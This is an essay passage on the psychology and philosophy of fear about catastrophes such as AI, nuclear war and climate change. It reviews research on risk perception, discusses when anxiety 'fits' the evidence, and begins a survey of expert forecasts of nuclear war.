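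Philips, Pachur and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* They had 153 students in Belgium choose between pairs of medicines with different side effects, such as a 10 per cent risk of insomnia against a larger risk of something milder. The students also chose between possible money losses, matched to what each student would pay to avoid each side effect. More than 80 per cent weighed the money losses by their probability, but when choosing between medicines, about 61 per cent seemed to ignore probability and avoid whichever side effect upset them more. Hurrying the students did not widen this gap, so mental overload is probably not the cause. The pricing of side effects is a noisy measure, but the result fits several similar earlier experiments.

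If this carries over to catastrophes, someone terrified by a 20 per cent chance of extinction may feel little relief on hearing that the chance is one in a thousand. But Sunstein himself says that focusing on the worst case can be sensible when nobody can assign probabilities at all, and some people think AI is such a case.

The same indifference to probability can produce too little fear. People's feelings depend far more on whether a danger seems possible at all than on whether its chance is small or moderate, so they may feel either alarm or nothing. W. Kip Viscusi and Wesley Magat found that people would pay much more to cut the risk of insecticide poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5, even though the second cut would prevent twice as many poisonings. Sunstein notes that people often treat a risk as non-existent even when the likelihood of harm over a lifetime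 is far from trivial. Someone who regards extinction from AI as science fiction may feel nothing when the odds rise from 1 to 10 per cent.

### What else raises fear

Vivid examples make a danger seem more likely as well as more frightening. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of instances, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In one study, people offered more for flight insurance that covered only death from terrorist acts than for insurance that covered death from any cause, although the second policy includes everything in the first. A terrorist act is easier to picture than death from "any cause". The effect wears off as memories fade, so purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline steadily. Insurers find it hard to sell flood cover even when the government heavily subsidises it.

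Even reassurance can increase fear, because explaining why a disaster is very unlikely still makes people picture it. People can picture nuclear war from real photographs and from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, which had a huge American audience. Their pictures of an AI catastrophe come from *The Terminator* and similar films, which may frighten some viewers but probably encourage others to treat the subject as entertainment.

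Uncertainty is distressing in itself. Archy de Berker and colleagues (2016) had volunteers guess whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a computer screen, and gave them a painful shock on the hand whenever there was one. Stress was highest when the chance of a shock was 50 per cent, and lower when a shock was certain. This conflicts with the older countdown studies, in which probability made no difference. Still, stress did not rise steadily with the expected harm in either case. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* attributes the widespread fear of new technologies to a shortage of answers. Some people find uncertainty much harder to bear than others do, a trait that matters in clinical theories of worry.

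People fear a danger less when they have some control over it, whether or not that control makes them safer. Many people are more nervous flying as passengers than driving, even though driving is much more dangerous. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than risks it has no choice about. Later researchers criticised that figure, which Starr had inferred from accident statistics, but Slovic's ratings also suggest that people accept more risk when they have a choice. A smoker worried about lung cancer can quit, but has no comparable way to reduce the risk from a nuclear exchange or a laboratory on another continent.

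People are especially upset when a danger comes from a source that was supposed to protect them. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) asked people to choose between two versions of a safety product, such as an airbag, smoke alarm or vaccine. Most chose the less protective version when the better one had a 0.01 per cent chance of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. When an equal risk came from another source instead, most chose the better version.

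Peter Sandman and colleagues found something similar when they compared nuclear waste with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into basements. At identical risk, people felt much more threatened by the waste and were more determined to act. The difference between the two sources affected their responses almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

AI companies keep building a product that their own staff warn may kill everyone. People who hear this may feel both fear and outrage, and may not be able to tell how much of their distress is about the size of the danger and how much is about the companies' conduct. The outrage may be entirely justified, but it doesn't show how likely the catastrophe is.

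### Numbers too large to feel

Fear often does not grow with the size of a disaster. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" to describe how survivors of Hiroshima stopped feeling in order to cope with what was around them. Slovic has since used it to describe how the feelings of people at a safe distance do not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims.

In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a hypothetical $10 million grant. When a disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it killed 290,000, the median was 100,000. In effect, people valued a saved life at about $1,100 in the first case and $100 in the second. They may have cared about the share of the problem solved, which is reasonable, but each person saved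 gains just as much whether the disease kills many people or few.

In another study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Daniel Kahneman attributed this to people picturing a single exhausted, oil-soaked bird and paying according to how that picture makes them feel. Probability neglect has the same mechanism, but here the number of victims changes while the image stays the same.

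There is less support for the popular idea that one named victim moves people more than many anonymous ones. Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about a hungry girl called Rokia and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study with about a thousand people, they found no such effect.

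Psychic numbing seems to contradict the research on dread risk, which holds that people fear a danger more if it can kill many at once. Both can be true if people fear deaths that happen together more than separate ones, but their fear soon stops rising as the number of deaths grows. A plane crash that kills 200 people is more frightening than 200 car crashes that kill one person each. A war that would kill 800 million people is not ten times as frightening as one that would kill 80 million, and perhaps no more frightening at all.

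Nobody can feel the difference between a large catastrophe and a far larger one, so people have to compare them by the number of deaths. A person whose grief grew in proportion to that number could not get out of bed if she thought about eight billion people dying. Feeling only mild unease about a danger therefore doesn't mean that she doubts it is serious.

### Thoughts of death

People may also stay calm because they refuse to think about their own death. Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986, makes the much stronger claim that people manage their terror of death by clinging to a worldview that gives their lives lasting meaning, such as a religion or nationalism. If so, reminding them of death should make them defend that worldview and turn against anyone who challenges it.

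In an early experiment, 22 municipal judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution in an imaginary case. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. Hundreds of experiments followed, most of them apparently successful.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, treat the theory as established and use it to explain why warnings that AI could cause extinction have not produced a mass movement. They argue that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" reminds people of their own death, so most people will dismiss it.

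Terror management theory has not held up well. In the Many Labs 4 project, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans wrote about either their own death or a neutral subject, then rated the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. According to the theory, thinking about death should have made them favour the patriotic writer more strongly. Across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants it did not, even where the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory objected that many of the laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned. But Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also found no effect in their own experiments, and most of the early studies were so small that chance and selective publication could have produced much of the original evidence.

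The simpler claim that people sometimes avoid frightening information does not depend on the theory. In the 1960s Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer that were mildly, moderately or very frightening. Those who saw the most frightening film were the least willing to have a chest X-ray, which might have revealed bad news, but they also cut down on smoking more than the others. People can evidently avoid a subject and still act on the danger, so a parent who refuses to read another article about AI is not necessarily ignoring the danger.

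### Slow starts and fast finishes

Fear can fall behind a danger that grows exponentially, because people tend to underestimate such growth. If water lilies double in area every day and will cover a pond on day 30, they cover only about 3 per cent of it on day 25, and most people would see no reason to hurry. In a 1975 study, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few numbers in a rapidly growing series, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to predict a later one. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

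Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias is why the public finds forecasts of AI systems that speed up their own improvement unrealistic. They may be right, but the bias matters only if the growth is exponential. The experiments don't show whether AI capabilities will keep doubling, or whether danger rises with capability. Someone who understands exponential growth could also find the forecasts unrealistic because they expect the doubling to stop.

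Climate change involves a different mistake about quantities that build up. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere like water in a bath, so its level rises as long as more flows in than drains away. John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney (2007) found that most of the MIT graduate students they tested thought the level could stabilise while emissions still exceeded removals. Someone who makes this mistake will expect warming to stop soon after emissions level off, and worry less than the physics warrants.

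### Calm bystanders

People also look at one another to judge whether something is an emergency. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a small vent in the wall to see how many would leave to report it within six minutes.

In an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in papers, 75 per cent of the students who were alone reported it. When three students who did not know the plan sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only 38 per cent of the groups. The figure would have been 98 per cent if each had been as likely to report it as a student alone. When a student sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who had been told to glance at the smoke, shrug and carry on writing, only 10 per cent reported it. The other students stayed, coughing, rubbing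 their eyes and waving the fumes away. Afterwards they said they had taken the smoke for steam, vapour from the air conditioning, or even "truth gas". None of them said the others' calm had influenced him.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, argued that a fire alarm's main use is social, because people who smell smoke already suspect a fire and the alarm lets them leave without embarrassment. He predicted that advanced AI would have no equivalent, so researchers would see their colleagues calmly at work and stay calm themselves until it was too late.

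The comparison with AI is weaker than the experiment itself. The calm people in the waiting room were actors who knew there was no fire, whereas a calm AI researcher may have good reasons for being calm. It is usually sensible to take cues from people who know more. Real crowds are also less passive than laboratory groups. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten.

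Alarm also spreads between people as easily as calm does. Molly Kinder stopped on the pavement because AI insiders were openly frightened, and a layperson might reasonably take them for the people closest to the danger. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause intense public concern. In its account, news organisations, campaigners and social groups can make a warning seem more or less serious as they pass it on. How alarming the warning feels to someone who receives it depends on everyone who has passed it on, as well as on the danger.

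### What misdirected dread costs

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road statistics for the following year with those for the previous five. Driving had increased, most of all on the long-distance rural highways that people would use in place of a flight, and fatal crashes stayed above their usual level for about twelve months. He estimated that the switch led to around 1,500 more road deaths, about six times the 246 passengers and crew killed on the four planes.

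Other researchers dispute the details. Garrick Blalock and colleagues (2009) allowed for weather, road conditions and existing trends, and attributed as many as 2,300 road deaths to the attacks. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) found that the extra deaths were concentrated in the north-east, and thought they came from stressed people driving badly rather than from more people driving. If Su's team is right, fear still killed people, but not by persuading them to drive instead of fly. The total could also be smaller than Gigerenzer's estimate.

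Dread can cause similar harm when it guides policy. After the accident at the Fukushima power plant in 2011, Germany closed nuclear reactors early and replaced much of their output with power from coal and gas. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Those deaths were spread across many hospitals and nobody could tell which patients the pollution had killed, so they aroused very little dread. Burning coal also added to climate change.

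### Why explaining a fear does not refute it

This research helps explain why people worry, but explaining a worry doesn't show that it is wrong. A sceptic might tell the frightened parent that she is worried about AI only because it is new, beyond her control and easy to picture from films. He may be right about every cause of her fear, but to show that she is mistaken, he would need evidence that the systems are safe or that the people building them can control them.

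Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. C. S. Lewis described a common version, in which one person assumes that another is wrong and goes straight on to explaining how he became so silly. The parent could equally reply that the sceptic is calm because he has no emotional response to large numbers, cannot picture exponential growth, and has calm friends. People can find a psychological explanation for any level of fear, so having one does not show which level is right.

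People who stopped flying in 2001 were wrong because driving the same distance was more dangerous, not because they felt dread. It took figures on deaths per mile to show that. Nuclear power is a less clear case. Slovic's team explained convincingly why the public feared it more than experts did, but people could not learn from that explanation what a serious accident would do. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 30 people within a few months, and a group led by the World Health Organization later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed might eventually die. That toll is far lower than many of the laypeople had imagined for a disastrous year, but much higher than anyone would have expected if they had applied odds of two million to one to reactors everywhere.

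The origin of a fear does matter when the fear is all someone has to go on. Suppose the parent first thought there was a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and then became very frightened. Suppose also that someone like her would become this frightened 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 70 per cent of the time if it were not. Her fear is then very weak evidence, and by the ordinary rules of probability it should raise her estimate to only about 11 per cent. If she would have been equally frightened either way, it should not change her estimate at all. Learning that would not be a reason to go below 10 per cent, because she would still have whatever evidence she had before.

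The same reasoning applies to her husband, who accepts the same facts and sleeps soundly. If he would sleep just as well in a world heading for disaster, neither of them can learn anything about AI from his calm.

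## What it means for an emotion to fit the facts

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it matches its object, as fear matches real danger and grief matches a real loss. James Fritz's *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* (2021) introduces the idea with two episodes of envy. A man hears that his rival at work has been promoted, and he envies her. He then learns that the report was false, yet some of the envy lingers. The lingering envy is a mistake in a way that the earlier envy was not, because he now knows that she has nothing new for him to envy. It is probably no more harmful or ignoble than before, since envy did him no good either time and a better man might not have felt any.

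Even his first pang did not match the facts, because there never was a promotion. It matched only what he had reason to believe, and philosophers often call such an emotion warranted rather than fitting. Szanto and Tietjen (2025), in *The Appropriateness of Political Emotions*, give the example of someone who envies a neighbour's apparent wealth without realising that there is little behind it, so the envy is warranted but not fitting.

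Someone who knew everything, including whether a nuclear war will break out in 2040, would have no uncertainty, and so perhaps nothing to be anxious about. Fritz therefore calls anxiety fitting when it matches the person's evidence. An engineer at an AI company and a parent who reads the news have different evidence, so the same level of anxiety could fit one of them and not the other.

### A bad feeling can still fit

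Suppose someone offers a woman $1,000 not to be amused by a very funny joke. The money gives her a good reason not to be amused, but the joke is still funny. Philosophers call this a "reason of the wrong kind" because it concerns what she would gain from her reaction rather than the joke itself. An emotion is prudent if it is good for the person who has it, so her amusement would be fitting but imprudent.

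Nearly everyone accepts that a bribe to feel an emotion doesn't make the emotion fit the facts, but it is easier to go wrong when the objection to an emotion is moral. In 2000 Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson accused moral philosophers of inferring that an emotion doesn't fit from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it, an error they named the moralistic fallacy. A joke's cruelty can be a reason not to laugh without making the joke any less funny, though some philosophers dispute that example. Their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, extends the point to fear. Something is fearsome if fear is the correct response to it, which is different from being able to frighten people, so widespread dread of nuclear power doesn't make it fearsome.

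People make similar mistakes about catastrophes, though they appeal to health more often than to morals. A friend may tell the frightened parent that worrying about AI is ruining her sleep and changing nothing, and conclude that she is overreacting. The worry may be ruining her sleep, but that has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Similarly, a campaigner may want people to be frightened because frightened people act, but that doesn't show that there is a danger.

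In January 2019 the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum, "I want you to feel the fear I feel every day." She wanted her listeners to act as if their house were on fire, because she said it was. Whether or not the comparison was accurate, this was the right kind of reason for fear, because it concerned the danger itself. Donald Trump later tweeted that she had an anger management problem and should "chill". Mosquera and Jylhä point out in *How to Feel About Climate Change?* (2022) that he did not explicitly say her feelings were out of proportion to the threat.

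### Shape and size

D'Arms and Jacobson also distinguished two ways an emotion can fail to fit. It has the wrong shape if it is the wrong kind of emotion for its object, such as fear of a harmless spider. It has the wrong size if it is too strong or too weak. A man who is beside himself with glee at finding a lollipop has the right kind of emotion, but it is far too strong. Fritz's *Unfitting Absent Emotion* (2023) gives an example of fear that is much too weak, in which a person hears on the news that a hurricane is about to destroy their home town and probably kill many of their friends and relatives, and feels only a tiny twinge.

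This distinction makes disagreements about catastrophe easier to follow. Someone who regards AI extinction as pure fantasy thinks anxiety about it has the wrong shape, because they see no threat. Someone who puts the odds at one in 10,000 may accept that a little anxiety is right and object only to the amount. The volunteers who offered almost as much money to avoid a remote chance of an electric shock as to avoid a near-certain one presumably had fear of the right shape, but it was probably the wrong size in at least one case.

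Bourban, in *Eco-Anxiety*, writes that excessive eco-anxiety can become pathological, and describes the excess partly as exaggerating the probabilities of environmental danger. This links illness to misjudgement, but a person who judges the odds correctly can still be ill with dread.

### When anxiety fits

Fritz starts with clear examples to find out what makes anxiety fitting. A person may face a serious financial loss, see a stranger unknowingly running a risk of injury, or notice that a valued relationship may be ending. In each case, some outcome would be bad, and the person's evidence doesn't settle whether it will happen. According to what he calls the Simple View, anxiety is fitting whenever those two conditions hold.

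Fritz uses an imaginary game, the Terrible Lottery, to show that anxiety can be fitting even when the chance of harm is very small. Somebody has put a slip with your name among 999 blank ones against your will. If the organisers draw your name, you must give away your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Your chance of losing is one in 1,000, and most people would agree that some anxiety is fitting. Fritz then raises the number of blanks to 99,999, for a chance of one in 100,000, and thinks that some anxiety still fits. Anyone who disagrees can imagine a worse penalty.

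The average confinement, its length multiplied by the chance of drawing the slip, is about two hours in the first version and just over a minute in the second. Few people would worry about a minute alone in a room, even if it were certain to happen. The lottery does support Fritz's claim that a slim chance doesn't rule out anxiety, so anxiety about an unlikely danger can have the right shape. But it doesn't show how much anxiety is fitting, and at one in 100,000 that may be very little.

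Anxiety may not fit every conceivable disaster. Many philosophers think that a person with a lottery ticket should keep an open mind about whether it will lose, however long the odds, because her evidence is only statistical. On this stricter account, anxiety fits only where an open mind is the rational response. Fritz can rationally believe that Bigfoot won't murder him tonight, so he needn't be anxious about that. But he can't rule out that he will get cancer, that a thief will steal his identity, or that his country will enter a new war within a year.

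Charlie Kurth adds in *The Anxious Mind* (2018) that anxiety is fitting only if the person has reason to examine the threat further and to take steps to reduce her exposure to it. This is plausible for everyday worries, such as anxiety about having left the stove on, which sends people back to the kitchen to check.

If the condition is correct, a person's anxiety about nuclear war is not fitting when she can neither learn anything useful about the risk nor protect herself, however likely war is. Most people can do something about a danger, such as read about it, vote, or move away from a coast. But once a parent had done everything she could, her anxiety would stop being fitting, even though the danger had not changed.

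Fritz rejects the condition because of cases like this one. Someone you love has just had surgery that was equally likely to leave them healthy or irreparably harmed. The operation is over, nobody can affect the result, and you can't learn it for five minutes. You have nothing to investigate and no exposure to reduce, yet anxiety during those five minutes seems clearly fitting. Fritz also suspects that Kurth's condition relies on the wrong kind of reason, since it makes fit depend on whether the emotion would be useful. Kurth's defenders would have to explain why fit should depend on whether a threat is relevant to action. The surgery case seems to refute the strict version of the condition.

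### Why we may all fall short

If the Simple View is right, anxiety is fitting toward an enormous range of possibilities. Grief is fitting only when there has been a loss, and indignation only when there has been an injustice, but anyone can think of a bad outcome that might happen. Fritz says we could think of millions from an armchair. The evening news adds more, such as storms, threatened jobs and strangers whose health depends on a government that may not help them.

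That would be harmless if fitting anxiety were optional. Fritz argues that it is required, in the way that tax law requires people who owe a return to file one. A restaurant that allows smoking on its patio, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to smoke there. Suppose you hear, never having known it before, that an environmental catastrophe on a huge scale is a serious possibility, and you feel only the twinge you would feel if your niece were about to stub her toe. That reaction is too weak. Fritz argues that if a twinge is too weak, feeling nothing must be too weak for the same reason.

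In his paper on absent emotion, Fritz supports this with a comparison to belief. If the evidence makes it reasonable to be about 80 per cent confident of something, a person who is 40 per cent confident is less reasonable, and one who is 1 per cent confident is less reasonable still. A rule that faulted both of them but excused someone whose confidence was zero would be bizarre.

Together, these claims imply that almost everyone falls short unless they feel anxious about a vast number of things. But anxiety is unpleasant, and feeling that much of it would be very bad for nearly anyone. Fritz concludes that fitting anxiety and prudent anxiety conflict almost all the time, for almost everyone.

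He considers three reasons why all that anxiety might be good for people. Anxiety can be useful, as when fear of a stock-market crash leads someone to spread her savings across different investments. But most of the bad news people hear concerns things they can't affect, so anxiety about it brings no such benefit.

Anxiety might also be good in itself, as a way of being in touch with the truth. To test this, Fritz imagines someone who has finished a book about historical atrocities and knows how to take their mind off it without later harm. They would still remember and believe what they had read. It is hard to accept they would be better off staying miserable.

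A third possibility is that decent people worry, and that being decent is good for them. Fritz returns to the hospital example and supposes that, while you wait for news, somebody injects you with a drug that temporarily removes all your anxiety. You would still care just as much about the patient, so your lack of anxiety would not be a moral failing. Kurth replies that a person who never felt anxiety might be unable to care about others in the right way. That may be true, but it supports having only some of the anxiety that Fritz thinks would fit.

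### Ways to resist the argument

Most of the objections have been to the step from possible misfortunes to a duty of near-constant worry. One answer is that only sufficiently serious threats call for anxiety, where seriousness depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely it is. Fritz tests this with a case in which you watch from behind an unbreakable transparent barrier as a child plays with a dangerous toy, which has about a 5 per cent chance of slipping and blinding the child in one eye. He says it would be unfitting to concentrate on the danger and stay perfectly calm throughout. Any threshold would therefore have to be low enough to include this case, and the evening news is full of outcomes that are both worse and more likely.

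The toy case is less secure than it looks. Most people would find a spectator callous for feeling nothing while a child risked blindness, but it is hard to tell whether they would be objecting that this reaction doesn't fit the facts or that it is uncaring. In a later paper, *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like* (2023), Fritz himself accepts, for this sort of reason, that intuitions about missing emotions are far from infallible guides to fit.

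Perhaps people fall short only when they are paying attention to a danger and feel nothing. Fritz objects that a selfish person could then escape all criticism by refusing to think about racial injustice. He argues that the conflict remains even without this objection, because nobody can avoid noticing a great many possible misfortunes. This seems right, but the demands would be much lighter. A person who thought about nuclear war for ten minutes a month would need to be anxious for about ten minutes a month.

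Fritz has since softened the claim that fitting emotions are required. His 2023 paper argues that an object sometimes makes a range of strengths fitting rather than a single one. If the range begins above zero, a person who feels nothing feels too little. If it includes zero, both a mild emotion and indifference are fitting. Suppose a careless mistake costs someone a $2.50 bank fee. Mild regret is fitting because the loss was avoidable, and indifference is also fitting because the loss is trivial. He also mentions a person who doesn't worry after hearing somewhat worrying news about the stock market, and says that many people would see nothing wrong with that.

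This removes many of the demands that made the original argument startling. It removes fewer of them for catastrophes, because feeling nothing is unlikely to be within the fitting range when there is a serious chance of mass death. In his work on absent emotion, published the same year, Fritz still holds that people very often fall short by feeling nothing, though often through no fault of their own. He calls a wholly fitting emotional life a remote ideal and doesn't think ordinary people should aim at it.

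Berker (2022) argues instead, in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, that fit belongs to a category of its own, separate both from what is required or permitted and from what is good or bad. For example, someone who passes a lovable cat in an animal shelter and notices its charms, but doesn't come to love it, seems to have done nothing wrong. Fritz replies that this view doesn't explain why a missing emotion seems to be a failing in some cases and not in others. Martin Shkreli, who raised the price of a life-saving medicine enormously, ought to feel ashamed in a way that nobody ought to love the cat.

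Fritz's argument also faces a problem about how to count outcomes. A person could treat an AI catastrophe in the next ten years as one possible outcome or as ten, one for each year, and could divide each of those by cause, all without changing the danger. If each outcome needs its own portion of anxiety, the amount that fits depends on how many outcomes she counts, which is absurd. If one feeling can cover them all, the huge number of possible misfortunes matters much less than Fritz's argument implies, and the total danger matters more.

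### Calm about a 5 per cent chance of extinction

If it is a mistake to feel nothing about a 5 per cent chance that one child loses an eye to a toy, it must be a mistake to feel nothing about a 5 per cent chance that humanity ends and every child dies.

But the same reasoning soon leads to conclusions that hardly anyone would accept. Suppose that seriousness is the number of people harmed multiplied by the probability, and that each death counts as no worse than the loss of an eye. With eight billion people alive, human extinction would then call for at least as much anxiety as the toy at any probability above about one in 160 billion. It would be a mistake to stay calm about almost any doomsday story that could conceivably be true. Either seriousness is not a simple product, or the toy case is convincing partly because we see a particular child.

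Bourban comes close to the opposite view, that probability can become less relevant when the possible loss is massive enough. He adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's good point that a danger isn't improbable just because we can't calculate its probability, so not knowing the odds doesn't justify calm. But if probability didn't matter at all, a one in a billion chance of extinction would warrant the same anxiety as a one in ten chance.

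At 5 per cent, though, neither difficulty does much to excuse someone who feels nothing. That is 50 times the chance of losing in the Terrible Lottery, and the penalty is far worse. A person who sincerely accepts the figure, thinks carefully about what it means and feels no unease at all is probably making a mistake, though one of feeling and not necessarily of belief. Fritz describes someone so exhausted that a horrifying tragedy produces only a faint twinge, although he knows it deserves more. The parent's husband may be like that about AI. Or he may be calm because he is asleep or making breakfast and isn't thinking about it, and it would be odd to fault him for that.

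The mistake could also be in the stated probability. Many of the American voters who told a pollster that AI would probably make humanity extinct did not count AI among their top two issues. If they meant it, they may well have worried too little for what they believed, but if they were only guessing, their calm may have fitted their evidence better than their answer did. Defining fit does not settle how likely extinction is or how much worry a given likelihood deserves, because both depend on further evidence.

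### Whether fitting anxiety may fade

Someone who began to fear nuclear war in 1983 may hardly think about it now, although thousands of warheads still exist. Philosophers have argued about a similar change in grief. In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Berislav Marušić writes that his grief over his mother's death has almost entirely passed, though she is still dead. If her death was the reason for his grief, he still has that reason and seems to be failing to respond to it. Yet it doesn't seem wrong to grieve less as time passes.

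Na'aman argues in *The Rationality of Emotional Change* that an emotion is part of a process, so whether it fits can depend on how long it has lasted. He therefore rejects the assumption behind the puzzle, that an emotion stays fitting as long as the facts that justify it stay the same. Deep grief may be fitting a month after a death because it is an early stage of mourning, but equally deep grief 20 years later may not be, even though the loss is no smaller.

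If anxiety worked the same way, people could be anxious about a danger when they first heard of it and then fittingly stop. Fritz doubts that it does. He imagines learning at 8 a.m. that someone you love will have surgery, and that you won't hear the result until a minute after midnight. It would be fitting to be more anxious at midnight than at noon, and perhaps more anxious than at any earlier time that day, so having already been anxious doesn't generally make further anxiety less fitting.

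But unlike a nuclear war, surgery has a set date, and anxiety can build as the news approaches. The surgery case shows that fitting anxiety may grow as the answer gets closer, but leaves open whether fitting anxiety may also fade when no answer is in sight. Na'aman's account could still apply to a danger with no set date.

Fritz has since proposed a more flexible answer for grief. In *A Permissive View of Fitting Emotional Change* (2025), he argues that an emotion that has weakened can still fit an unchanged object, and so can one that later returns in force. In *Love and Other Emotions Across Time* (2025), Tillman argues that coming and going can itself be a fitting pattern, so grief may flare and subside while remaining just as appropriate to a permanent loss. Both accounts suit long-lasting dangers well. The parent could be frightened on the evening she reads a warning, forget it for a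 month and be frightened again, and her anxiety could fit the danger throughout.

Catastrophes also differ from bereavements in that a death is settled, while the evidence about a possible disaster keeps changing. This makes the puzzle less severe, because anxiety should change with the evidence. Suppose someone accepts a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly over the period. If five years pass without disaster and she learns nothing else, the chance for the remaining five is only about 5.3 per cent, so less anxiety is fitting. But if the danger is about the same every year, as some people think the danger of nuclear war is, a quiet decade does not reduce it. Someone who has grown calm about such a danger should be able to say whether she has learned something reassuring or merely got used to the threat. Getting used to it may be forgivable, and on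 Na'aman's view may even be fitting, but it is not evidence that the danger has shrunk.

### Enjoying a warm day

Climate change has made this question familiar outside philosophy. In August 2019, after a run of unusually hot summers, the Swedish newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* ran the headline "Can we enjoy, or should we be ashamed?" (in translation). Mosquera and Jylhä call such conflicts affective dilemmas, in which a person has reasons for incompatible feelings and can't tell how to feel overall.

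They think we can resolve this by asking what each emotion is about. A warm afternoon is pleasant, so pleasure in the warmth is fitting. The afternoon is also part of a dangerous trend, so fear of the trend is fitting. Someone who says the day isn't really pleasant because greenhouse gases helped warm it is giving the wrong kind of reason, like someone who says a joke can't be funny because it is cruel.

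The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's account of reasons suggests an objection. On his account, a sadist's pleasure gives us no reason to promote what he does, not even one that other reasons outweigh, because its source cancels its value. A critic could say that climate change cancels the value of a warm day in the same way. Mosquera and Jylhä reply that cruelty may be bad in itself, whereas climate change has both harmful and beneficial effects, so it is less clear that it cancels the pleasure. The sadist also enjoys the harm itself, so he is more like someone who takes pleasure in floods than someone who enjoys the sun.

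Mosquera and Jylhä are less convincing about whether people in mild climates have warrant for fear. Most people there find the heat pleasant or tolerable, and in one survey about 60 per cent of Americans said they would rather live somewhere hotter, against 29 per cent who preferred somewhere colder. Mosquera and Jylhä suggest that this could keep people from recognising that they are in apparent danger, so that fear would not be warranted. But liking hot weather isn't evidence that warming is safe. Someone who believes that climate change is dangerous, and that it is making her summers hotter, has evidence of danger even if she enjoys the heat.

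Feelings about a catastrophe can conflict without any of them being wrong. A person can be glad and uneasy at once, even though nobody can both go to the beach and stay at home. Mosquera and Jylhä say that in a dilemma such as the warm day, ambivalence may be the most fitting response.

Hope and anxiety can also both fit the same future, since each requires an outcome that is still uncertain. Mosquera and Jylhä distinguish hope from confidence. Confidence that the world will solve climate change by a certain date may not fit the evidence, but it can still be fitting to hope for this despite long odds. The parent could therefore be anxious that AI will kill her children and hopeful that it won't, and at the same time angry with the companies that build it if their conduct deserves anger.

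Knowing that all of them fit doesn't tell her which to encourage. Fritz says his argument leaves this open, because it doesn't settle how much weight fit should have against a person's well-being. Some philosophers think that fit has no authority over what anyone should ultimately do or feel, and that prudence should decide whenever the two conflict. Others give both some weight. Amia Srinivasan argues that people who tell victims of injustice to give up fitting anger for their own good must show why prudence should take priority, and she suspects that such advice can serve to control the victims. Anyone who tells a frightened person to calm down should also have to show this, and sometimes they can. If the parent's anxiety matches the danger but has kept her awake for months and led to nothing useful, she has a strong reason to try to feel less of it, which she can do without believing that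 the danger is any smaller.

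## How likely nuclear, climate and AI catastrophes are

How much anxiety a danger warrants depends partly on how likely it is, and the evidence for that is very different for each of the three dangers. Climate scientists project warming from measurements and physics. People who study nuclear weapons can draw on 81 years without a nuclear war and a list of near misses. Estimates for AI rest on the judgement of people who have thought about the risk and disagree about it.

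An estimate is of little use to a worried person unless she knows what event it covers, over what period, who made it and how. Numbers are also more useful than vague words. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 per cent chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as encouragement. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why it asks experts for percentages. It also cites a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

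### Nuclear war

Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters" for the probability that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people before 2045, a century after Hiroshima. Superforecasters are people who have beaten experts and intelligence analysts in contests to predict world events. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

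The median specialist put the probability at 5 per cent, the median superforecaster at 1 per cent and a sample of the US public at 10 per cent. Williams and colleagues also cite polls in which the share of Americans who thought a nuclear war likely within ten years rose from 34 per cent in February 2022 to 67 per cent two years later, so the public is much more pessimistic than either group of forecasters.

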